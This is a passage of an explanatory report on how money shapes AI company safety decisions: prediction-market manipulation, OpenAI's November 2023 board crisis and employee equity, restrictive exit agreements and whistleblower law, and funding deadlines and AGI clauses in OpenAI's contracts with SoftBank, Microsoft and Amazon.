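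Santos controlled the outcome, but his misleading posts moved the price, and there is no evidence that he stayed away in order to win. The CFTC settled with him on July 31, in its first manipulation case involving a prediction market. According to Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading* (2026), he agreed to give up about $17,500 in profit, pay a penalty of the same size and stop trading on regulated exchanges for three years. Kalshi then banned him for life and fined him $71,356, according to NPR's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life*.

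In all, Santos owed about $106,000, six times his profit. If that were the only deterrent, a scheme like his would still make money on average for anyone with less than about a one-in-six chance of getting caught.

Santos did not face an insider-trading charge because, as Akin Gump explained, he could not misappropriate information about his own plans from himself. That reasoning would not apply to an AI executive who bet on a release, because the release plan belongs to the company. Kalshi's rules also forbid trading by anyone with influence over the outcome, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". In June 2026 Kalshi added mandatory employment checks for sensitive markets, according to Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets*.

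Regulators could also remove the riskiest contracts. The CFTC proposed new rules that month in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). In a passage quoted in ESPN Today's *No injuries, no props*, the commission argued that a contract is more likely to harm the public interest when knowledge of the event is "highly concentrated", for example in one person or in people who may not legally trade. A secret launch date fits that description fairly well, so the final wording of the rules could also affect release contracts.

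### Moving the price instead

A bettor who can't change a release can still try to change what people believe about it. Economists long thought that the effects of such attempts faded quickly. In 1998 Colin Camerer described an experiment in which he placed bets on randomly chosen racehorses and canceled them about 12 minutes later. The bets' effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. A 2004 review by Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz concluded that manipulation had little visible effect on prices after a short transition.

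Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on 817 markets on Manifold, many of them about AI. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned each market to have its price raised by 5 percentage points by buying "yes" contracts, lowered by 5 points by buying "no" contracts, or left alone. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

The purchases opened a gap of 10 points between the "yes" and "no" groups. The gap shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60, so more than half of the effect of a single trade remained. This is probably because some traders take a price rise as a sign that someone knows something, so fewer of them bet against it.

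Markets with more traders recovered faster. In markets with an above-median number of traders, 33% of the shift disappeared within a week, compared with 17% in the others. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, recovered by 47%, although this difference was less statistically certain.

Manifold's users were mostly playing for status and donations to charity, which might have made them slow to correct a wrong price. Rasooly and Rozzi therefore repeated the experiment on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. They moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap lasted all six days for which they had full data, though it seemed to close faster than in the main experiment.

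The random assignment makes this better evidence than Camerer's short-lived bets or the studies of past manipulation attempts, in which nobody could know what the price would otherwise have been. But the main experiment's markets had only 27 traders on average, while the GPT-6 contract listed by Struct had 492, so a small push to that contract's price would probably fade faster. Rasooly and Rozzi suggested, but have not tested, that a large purchase might affect the price for longer in a market with a lot of money in it, because the purchase would cost more to reverse and look more like inside knowledge.

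### Could a price put pressure on a company?

Financial news sites sometimes report these prices as news. On October 10, 2026, Polymarket posted that there was a 40% chance of Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) called the figure "far too high for investors with exposure to AI infrastructure to ignore". The article gave no evidence of a planned pause apart from the price. A trader who pushed up the price of this bet on a safety decision could have alarmed investors in chip companies without knowing anything about Anthropic's plans.

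Alethea's *Manufactured Odds* (2026) warns that false stories about companies can spread faster than official corrections when people are betting on the subject, and that this puts pressure on communications and legal teams. Alethea sells protection against disinformation, so it has a reason to emphasize the danger. Still, a company could plausibly face questions from customers because a betting market had put the chance of a launch that week at 90%.

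It is harder to see why that would change the launch, because the company's managers know more about their own schedule than the market does. They may also distrust the price. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2022) found that people acting as managers in experiments made too little use of market information when they merely suspected manipulation. Any pressure would have to come from customers or investors who believed the price and expected the company to act on it. No AI company is known to have changed a release date for this reason, and a rival's launch would normally attract far more attention than a betting price.

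### How large a market would have to be

The claim that bets on release dates already put pressure on AI companies is weak. In mid-2026, Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?* had ten contracts with combined liquidity of about $56,000. Struct recorded $365,000 of trading on the release of GPT-5.5 by the end of June. An AI company that sells $50 billion of services a year takes in almost $1 billion a week, so bets would probably have to reach hundreds of millions of dollars to matter to the business as a whole.

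A much smaller bet could tempt an individual employee. The release manager in the table needs 100,000 contracts, which means spending about $40,000 without pushing the price far above 40 cents. The GPT-6 contract was too thinly traded for that, but the largest release contracts may not be. Struct showed $1.21 million of trading on whether Anthropic would release a Claude Mythos model by June 9, 2026, and trading on the Gemini 3.0 contract reached $6 million. The 13 new wallets used to bet on OpenAI's browser put in a total of $309,486, which would buy about 774,000 contracts at 40 cents. If one person owned all the wallets, that would be enough on these assumptions to tempt even the junior employee.

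A chief executive would need a market several times larger, with room for one person to bet $2.5 million. Some political markets are already that big. CryptoNewz's *Coinbase's Armstrong Made Prediction Markets Look 'Fun.'* (2025) contrasted the Coinbase bets with a $22 million market on New York's mayoral election, where it took a very large sum to move the price by 10%. That depth makes the price harder to manipulate, but it makes manipulating the outcome more profitable, because a bettor can buy more contracts before the price rises. If release contracts grew to that size, the people who set release dates would have more reason to bet. The largest position one person could build without giving the plan away is a better measure of the danger than trading volume, since the same contracts can change hands many times.

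## Employee shares and the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, while employees were waiting to sell shares at about three times the price of a sale earlier that year. Many employees had far more than $40,000 at stake in the board's decision. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

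At the time, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's commercial business, an arrangement the company has since changed. On Friday, November 17, the board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" (Fortune, 2023) and gave no further explanation. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day.

By early Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had announced that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. At least 725 of about 770 employees had signed by Tuesday, according to Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023). Late that night, OpenAI took Altman back.

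### What each outcome meant for the shares

OpenAI's staff held profit units rather than ordinary shares. Victor and Woo's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* described these units as essentially rights to the company's future profits. Investors had bought some of them in an earlier tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $27 billion. In November a group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital was offering to buy more at a valuation of $86 billion. That offer was due to close at the beginning of December, according to Fortune's *A breakdown of the OpenAI "boardroom coup" that ousted CEO Sam Altman* (2023).

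Altman's dismissal put the share sale in doubt. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected either no sale or a lower price. The deal resumed after Altman's return, and The Information reported that investors would buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more. According to HRKatha, OpenAI gave staff an extra month, until January 5, 2024, to decide whether to sell.

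Suppose an employee held units worth $1 million at the earlier valuation. The table shows roughly what those units would have been worth under each outcome. It ignores dilution, and the halved valuation in the second row is invented.

| Outcome | The share sale | Value of the units |
|---|---|---|
| Altman returns | Goes ahead at $86 billion | About $3.2 million, part of it soon available in cash |
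| Altman stays out and most staff remain | Investors withdraw or offer less | About $1.6 million at half the valuation, with no certain date for cash |
| Most staff join Microsoft | Probably canceled | Perhaps very little, unless Microsoft makes up the loss |

If current staff alone had sold the full $1 billion, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each. The real average was probably lower, because former employees and other investors could sell too, but it was still a large sum to lose over a weekend.

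### Did the shares drive the letter?

The letter demanded the return of the management that investors had agreed to back, and the share sale depended on that return. Some employees later described a partly financial motive. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), retelling a Business Insider story, reported that staff had little wish to work for Microsoft because they thought it was bureaucratic and expected to lose money by moving.

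That account explains why employees might threaten to leave to protect their shares, even though leaving would have hurt them financially. An employee who left for Microsoft would have given up unvested units and helped destroy the value of the vested ones. Staff who signed the letter for the money must therefore have expected the board to give in.

The number of signatures suggests that the pending sale was not employees' only reason for signing. Only about 45 had not signed, but probably many more than that were too new to have much to sell, because OpenAI had grown quickly since it released ChatGPT a year earlier. A 2025 sale was open only to people who had spent at least two years at the company, according to Fortune (2025). If a similar rule applied in 2023, many newcomers signed with no prospect of cash that winter. They still had some financial interest in the company's survival, because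 they held units that would vest later.

Loyalty and distrust of the board are plausible motives too. The board gave staff very little reason to take its side. Much of the later evidence comes from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company of abandoning its founding mission. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" about Altman's alleged lack of candor, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Junior engineers were unlikely to get a better explanation than he did. Altman testified that the board told him only that he had been less than forthcoming, Quartz (2026) reported. Both men had an interest in making the board look unreasonable, but the board's public statement was indeed short.

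Microsoft's offer also made signing safer. Microsoft said OpenAI's staff would be welcome in the new lab, so even an employee with no shares could threaten to quit without much fear of unemployment.

Not everyone followed their financial interest. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, helped remove Altman despite having a financial stake in the company. Musk's lawyers later cited that stake when they asked the judge to treat Sutskever as a hostile witness. Altman, who fought to return, had no "true equity", according to an investor who spoke to Fortune at the time.

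It is plausible but unproven that the shares drove the employees' letter. Money, loyalty, distrust and a safe job offer all gave staff reason to sign, and the letter alone doesn't show how much each mattered. The shares probably made staff quicker to sign and less willing to wait for the board to explain itself. A better test would be to compare how soon recent hires signed with how soon employees with millions of dollars in shares to sell did.

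### Was the dismissal about safety?

Shortly after Altman's return, Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023) reported in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* that several researchers had written to the board before his dismissal to warn of a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Two unnamed people called the letter a key development before Altman's removal.

Later accounts from people involved have a different emphasis. Helen Toner, a board member who supported the dismissal, testified that the reason was a "pattern of behavior" involving "honesty and candor" rather than any single action, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Sutskever had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, which makes a sudden reaction to one discovery less likely.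 Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a loss of trust and not concern about product safety or the pace of development. The trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle the question, as the jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late.

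Altman's candor with the board was partly a safety matter, because the board was supposed to supervise releases. Toner testified that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, and directors can't order more testing of a product they don't know about. In a 2024 podcast she had also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. His dismissal was partly a dispute over the information the board needed to decide whether to hold back a model, though it was probably not a decision to hold back a particular one.

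The crisis changed who would make safety decisions at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the company, told Fortune (2024) that the board lost three members who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. OpenAI's outside directors had held no equity, which was meant to keep their judgment free of financial interest. But they couldn't run the company without its staff, who did hold equity.

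### The exit agreements

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. The company asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement, and he refused.

The terms became public on May 17, when the journalist Kelsey Piper described them in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, she wrote that the agreement barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity.

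The penalty was severe because staff had already earned that equity. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing. That was about 85% of his family's net worth.

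Altman apologized the day after Piper's story. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes his statement that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published leaked documents, including incorporation papers from April 2023 with Altman's signature. Gizmodo took the documents as a sign that he knew. Executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely, so the signature doesn't prove he knew, but it makes his ignorance harder to excuse.

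OpenAI soon dropped the terms. It wrote to former employees that it had not canceled their vested units and would not cancel them, whether or not they had signed. It also wrote that it would not enforce the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his equity.

In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws protected only reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were still legal. They also asked companies not to punish criticism about risk by withholding vested financial benefits. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, and it set up an anonymous hotline for employees, according to Platformer's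 *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

### How a stake can silence a warning

A former employee who must choose between speaking and keeping their shares will speak if

V > q × E

Here V is what speaking out is worth to the person, E is the value of their shares, and q is their own estimate of the chance of losing them. With $2 million in shares and a 25% chance of losing them, V must exceed $500,000 for the person to speak out. OpenAI says it never took anyone's vested equity, but the clause could still keep people quiet as long as they thought the company might take theirs.

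Silence of this kind can change a release decision even when the person who makes it has no bonus or bet. In the first section's invented example, an executive chose to test because cutting the chance of an accident by 0.5 percentage points was worth $200,000 to them, more than the $150,000 from an immediate release. Suppose a researcher who has found a serious fault keeps quiet, so the executive believes testing would cut the chance by only 0.3 points. Testing then appears to be worth $120,000, less than an immediate release, and the executive releases the model.

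Former employees are less likely to influence a particular launch, but they can tell customers, journalists and regulators what they know. When they say nothing, a company is less likely to face consequences for taking a risk, which lowers k, the share of the harm that its decision-makers bear. Their silence is also harder for outsiders to detect than a rushed launch, because outsiders can't count warnings that nobody gave.

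Kokotajlo believed that this kind of pressure affected research too. He told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish work on the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence. He didn't attribute this to equity, and an ordinary fear of annoying an employer could explain it.

### Larger sales since 2023

Employees now have more to lose than they did in November 2023. OpenAI staff sold $1.5 billion of stock to SoftBank in November 2024. In October 2025 they sold $6.6 billion at a valuation of $500 billion, although OpenAI had authorized sales of up to $10.3 billion, according to Gilbert (2025). In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought $7 billion of stock, about seven times the amount planned for the November 2023 sale. Outside investors had bought the stock in earlier sales, as 金融界 reported, so people who wanted cash now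 depended on OpenAI to buy their shares as well as organize the sale.

Joshua Achiam, a longtime OpenAI researcher, confirmed in court in May 2026 that his equity was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). If he had the same 25% chance of losing it, V would have to exceed $2.5 million.

Selling shares can also make people freer to speak, because a former employer can't easily take back the proceeds. Someone who has sold half of a $10 million holding has $5 million left to forfeit. Employees are probably most cautious when they hold a lot of unsold stock and expect to sell it soon, in a tender offer or at the end of a lock-up like Anthropic's.

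### Protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of AI models trained with extremely large amounts of computing power. These developers may not use contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk, or retaliate against them for doing so. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to deal with the problem, according to the statute's text on FindLaw.

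If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished them anyway. The law also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel and to tell their directors about the reports every quarter. Directors like Toner would therefore have a source of information other than the chief executive.

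The protection for reports of risk is narrow, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. It covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and it excludes contractors, who often test models for faults. The danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But the law protects all employees who report violations of it, including a large developer's false statements about how it manages catastrophic risks. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, about 0.5% of what Kokotajlo stood to lose, though an employee can also sue for damages.

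SB 53 might have protected a report by Kokotajlo to the attorney general, but he wanted to be free to warn the public, and the law does not cover interviews or open letters. New York's whistleblower law covers more kinds of danger than SB 53, since it can protect a report about serious harm to even one person. In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nobody has broken a law. That bill and two similar proposals were still pending in August 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

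Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who knew of no law that protected such a disclosure and thought there probably shouldn't be one. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the researchers said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety.

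OpenAI said the safety researchers it fired had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. But dismissal usually ends vesting, so an employee fired for a disclosure can lose a lot of money even if the company never touches vested shares.

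## OpenAI contracts that tied money to a deadline and a definition

Less than a year after Altman's return, OpenAI accepted $6.6 billion from investors on the condition that it change its nonprofit-controlled structure within two years. A much larger investment in 2025 came with an earlier deadline. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft depended on how AGI was defined, because Microsoft stood to lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built AGI.

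The contracts affected who controls OpenAI and who may use its models. No public evidence shows that they changed a decision to test, release or withhold a particular model.

### The price of missing a date

Investors had reason to dislike OpenAI's old structure because the board's first duty was to the nonprofit's mission and the earliest investors' profits were capped. The October 2024 funding round valued the company at $157 billion, and Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not finish converting to a for-profit company within two years. The Peak, citing a New York Times story, reported that the money would turn into debt. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* described a milder term that let some investors renegotiate or withdraw.

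The practical effect would have been similar in each case. Unlike a shareholder, a lender has a right to repayment when a company struggles. Repaying the whole round would have cost OpenAI nearly as much as the approximately $7 billion it had already spent on training models that year, by The Peak's figure.

On March 31, 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion, and planned to bring in co-investors to supply about $10 billion of it. The first $10 billion arrived in April, and up to $30 billion was due in December. SoftBank Group (2025) told its shareholders that the December commitment would drop to $10 billion if OpenAI did not meet certain conditions. According to Fortune (2025), the main condition was that OpenAI complete its restructuring by the end of the year, and missing it would cut SoftBank's own total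 from $30 billion to $20 billion. OpenAI therefore risked losing $10 billion from SoftBank and perhaps another $10 billion from the co-investors, though it could look for other investors.

Whether a charity should control an AI company is a question with no natural deadline. A clause like SoftBank's gives it one, and from then on each month of discussion has a price:

cost of another month = increase in the chance of missing the deadline × cost of missing it

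Missing the deadline would cost OpenAI less than the full $20 billion, because it would keep the shares it had meant to sell. If it had to raise the same sum elsewhere at a valuation of $200 billion (an invented figure), it would have to sell 10% of the company instead of 6.7%. The additional 3.3% would be worth $10 billion at the original valuation. If another month of talks in April raised the chance of missing the deadline by one percentage point, the expected cost of that month would be $100 million. In December, another month might raise the chance by 50 points, for an expected cost of $5 billion.

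The arguments for and against nonprofit control are the same in December as in April, but by then a director who wants to hold out for stronger safeguards has to believe they are worth $5 billion.

The deadline also helped anyone whose consent OpenAI needed. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could challenge the restructuring in court, and Microsoft had to agree to new terms. None of them stood to lose SoftBank's money, so they could wait longer than OpenAI.

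### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on October 9, 2024, a week after the funding round. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) recounts that Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would still control.

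SoftBank accepted that compromise. The Information reported that its board had approved the remaining $22.5 billion on condition that the restructuring went through, though Reuters (2025), which relayed the report on October 25, could not verify it. OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, about two months before SoftBank's deadline and eleven months before the deadline from the 2024 round. SoftBank paid on December 26, which brought its stake to about 11%, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). The investors evidently cared more about getting ordinary shares, and eventually a stock market listing, than about removing the nonprofit.

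Microsoft held roughly 27% of the new company, worth about $135 billion, according to OpenAI (2025). The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them, so these percentages do not determine who runs the company.

The attorneys general attached conditions to their consent, several of which concern safety decisions. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. In the decision rule from the first section, this should reduce r, the revenue from an earlier release, to zero. But directors must first recognize that a question concerns safety. If they treated a launch date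 as an ordinary commercial matter, they could still consider the revenue.

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the foundation's board rather than the company's. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and, according to the Delaware statement, can halt the release of a model "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". This matters because a developer usually writes its own thresholds, and a committee that could only enforce them could not act on a danger that nobody had anticipated.

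The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receive the same information as its directors. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or a change in the company's mission. California can hire experts to review either change at the foundation's expense.

Some of the protections are weaker than they look. The foundation's control lasts only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its own board may give up. OpenAI must warn California before materially changing the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not let the attorney general veto the change.

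### Was control kept or lost?

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit". Altman's dismissal is the best counterexample, but the board could not keep him out, so Weissman's criticism has some merit.

The two boards also share most of their directors. The conditions require only two members of the foundation's board, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board. A director who sits on both has to supervise decisions they helped make. OpenAI agreed to train these directors every year in their duties to each board, which seems a modest remedy.

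Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against the original plan, still considered the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). But it counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan. It gave the most weight to the rule that directors put the mission ahead of shareholders on safety.

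OpenAI replies in *Our structure* that the nonprofit has "always" controlled the for-profit business, both before and after the change. The nonprofit is also much richer. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, and *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* (Nolan, 2025) reports that it promised to spend $25 billion on health research and protection against AI risks. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that the concessions he had secured would keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and give priority to safety.

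The money addresses the complaint that the public received too little for a charity's assets, but it does not address Weissman's worry and may make it more serious. If halting a release cut the valuation of a $500 billion company by 10%, a foundation holding 26% of the company would lose $13 billion on paper. The foundation's directors may not let that affect a safety decision, but the loss would still reduce what the foundation can give away.

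The committee's power to stop a release predates the restructuring. The California memorandum traces it to a resolution of September 2024, before either funding deadline existed, and describes the committee's right of approval as "consistent with current practice". The restructuring turned that internal resolution, which the board could have reversed quickly, into a commitment to two attorneys general. This makes the power more durable, but neither state's conditions required OpenAI to test a particular model for longer or to hold one back.

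The funding deadlines probably explain why the restructuring finished in 2025, and they may have strengthened the safety conditions by making OpenAI more eager to settle. But OpenAI probably wanted to restructure for other reasons. It already planned to do so when it raised the 2024 money, and according to The Decoder, Altman said at a New York Times conference that the founders would have "picked a different structure" if they had foreseen needing such large investments.

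### A contract that depended on AGI

When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI offered to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from then on. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under a company rule quoted by Fortune (2024), OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built such a system, and Microsoft's license would not cover it.

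OpenAI originally included the clause as a safety measure, to prevent commercial use of a potentially powerful technology, according to The Decoder. The nonprofit board, most of whose members held no equity, could in principle deny OpenAI's biggest investor access to the company's most capable system by declaring that the system was AGI.

The definition was hard to apply, though. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* raises the question of how to measure a system's economic value before it is used, or when legal or ethical concerns slow its use. A model that OpenAI withheld because it was dangerous would do very little economically valuable work, so there would be little evidence that it was AGI.

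A 2023 agreement replaced the judgment with a profit threshold. AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total, according to documents described by The Information and quoted by Willison. This threshold was easier to calculate but had little to do with danger. A model that could help someone build a weapon would not count unless it could also earn that much, while a harmless and very popular office assistant might. The threshold also protected Microsoft, which would keep its license until OpenAI could pay it everything it was owed.

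By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were arguing openly. Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they would soon be able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's Satya Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized by OODA Loop. Nadella had dismissed self-declared AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, Landymore took that phrase as evidence of a wider rift. Both views may have been sincere, but each also suited the financial interests of the executives' own company.

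Microsoft received 20% of OpenAI's sales, according to a CNBC report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2026). Suppose OpenAI sold $50 billion of services a year (an invented figure) and a finding of AGI ended the payments. If that finding came six months earlier, OpenAI would save $5 billion. Microsoft would recover about $1.35 billion of that through a 27% stake in OpenAI, for a net loss of about $3.65 billion.

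### The expert panel and the end of the clause

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI's board could no longer decide alone that the company had reached AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and would now include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft would keep its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, until AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until AGI or 2030, whichever came first.

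An outside panel was an improvement in principle, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not announce its members, its criteria or a definition of AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the companies with the most at stake were still making the decision. If they could choose the experts and write the test, the panel's independence would depend on how they did both.

On April 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement so that nothing in the announced terms depends on AGI. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. Its license still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

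| Terms | What a finding of AGI would have done | Who gained from an early finding | Who gained from a late one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: OpenAI's board decides | Put the new system outside Microsoft's license | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| 2023: ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | The same, but only after systems could earn that much | OpenAI, though an early finding became much less likely | Microsoft |
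| October 2025: an expert panel verifies | Ended the revenue share, exclusive cloud sales and access to research methods | OpenAI and rival cloud companies | Microsoft |
| April 2026: payments no longer depend on technology | Nothing in the announced terms | Nobody | Nobody |

Microsoft had one reason to want an early finding that AGI had been reached under the 2025 terms. The new terms let it pursue AGI itself, which The Decoder noted it had previously been barred from doing until 2030. But if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models had to stay within limits on computing power.

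OpenAI never publicly invoked the clause while it was in force, so no model left Microsoft's license because of it. The contract may have affected how executives talked about their models, but talk of being close to AGI also helps attract investors and staff, so the clause's effect is hard to isolate.

Its removal did change how safety decisions are structured. Under the 2019 terms, OpenAI's board could deny Microsoft its most advanced system. The October 2025 terms give Microsoft a right to such systems for several years, subject to guardrails that neither company has publicly defined. The Safety and Security Committee can halt OpenAI's own releases, but the published terms do not specify whether Microsoft could use a model whose release the committee had halted.

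The funding deadline may have contributed to that loss. Landymore reported that OpenAI had so far failed to win Microsoft's approval for its restructuring and was considering an antitrust complaint. Microsoft announced its support on the same day it gained rights to models built after AGI. If the approaching deadline made OpenAI more willing to concede, the same pressure that helped the attorneys general protect the committee's powers also helped Microsoft weaken an older safeguard. This is an inference from the timing, and Microsoft had plenty of other leverage, including the computing power it supplied.

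### New funding and a later listing

In February 2026, Amazon was negotiating an investment in OpenAI that would again tie money to AGI. Amazon would invest $15 billion immediately and another $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued an IPO, according to *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026), a Reuters report citing The Information. According to Tom's Hardware, the investment was part of a $110 billion round that included $30 billion each from SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia and valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money.

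OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration of AGI under both contracts. A declaration would have cost Microsoft money and required Amazon to pay. Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. OpenAI had not gone public by then, and it is unclear whether OpenAI met one of the reported conditions, the final contract contained different ones, or Amazon waived them.

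The date of OpenAI's listing has moved several times. In August 2026, Sarah Friar, its finance chief, told staff to expect the listing in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). By mid-September, OpenAI had ruled out 2026 and said it was prioritizing safety, according to *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026). In November, Greg Brockman said the company expected to be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026).

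OpenAI had plausible reasons to wait besides safety. Dina noted that OpenAI's losses were widening and that Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue. On December 1, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it had hoped. Amazon had also already paid the $35 billion, so OpenAI no longer needed a listing to collect it.

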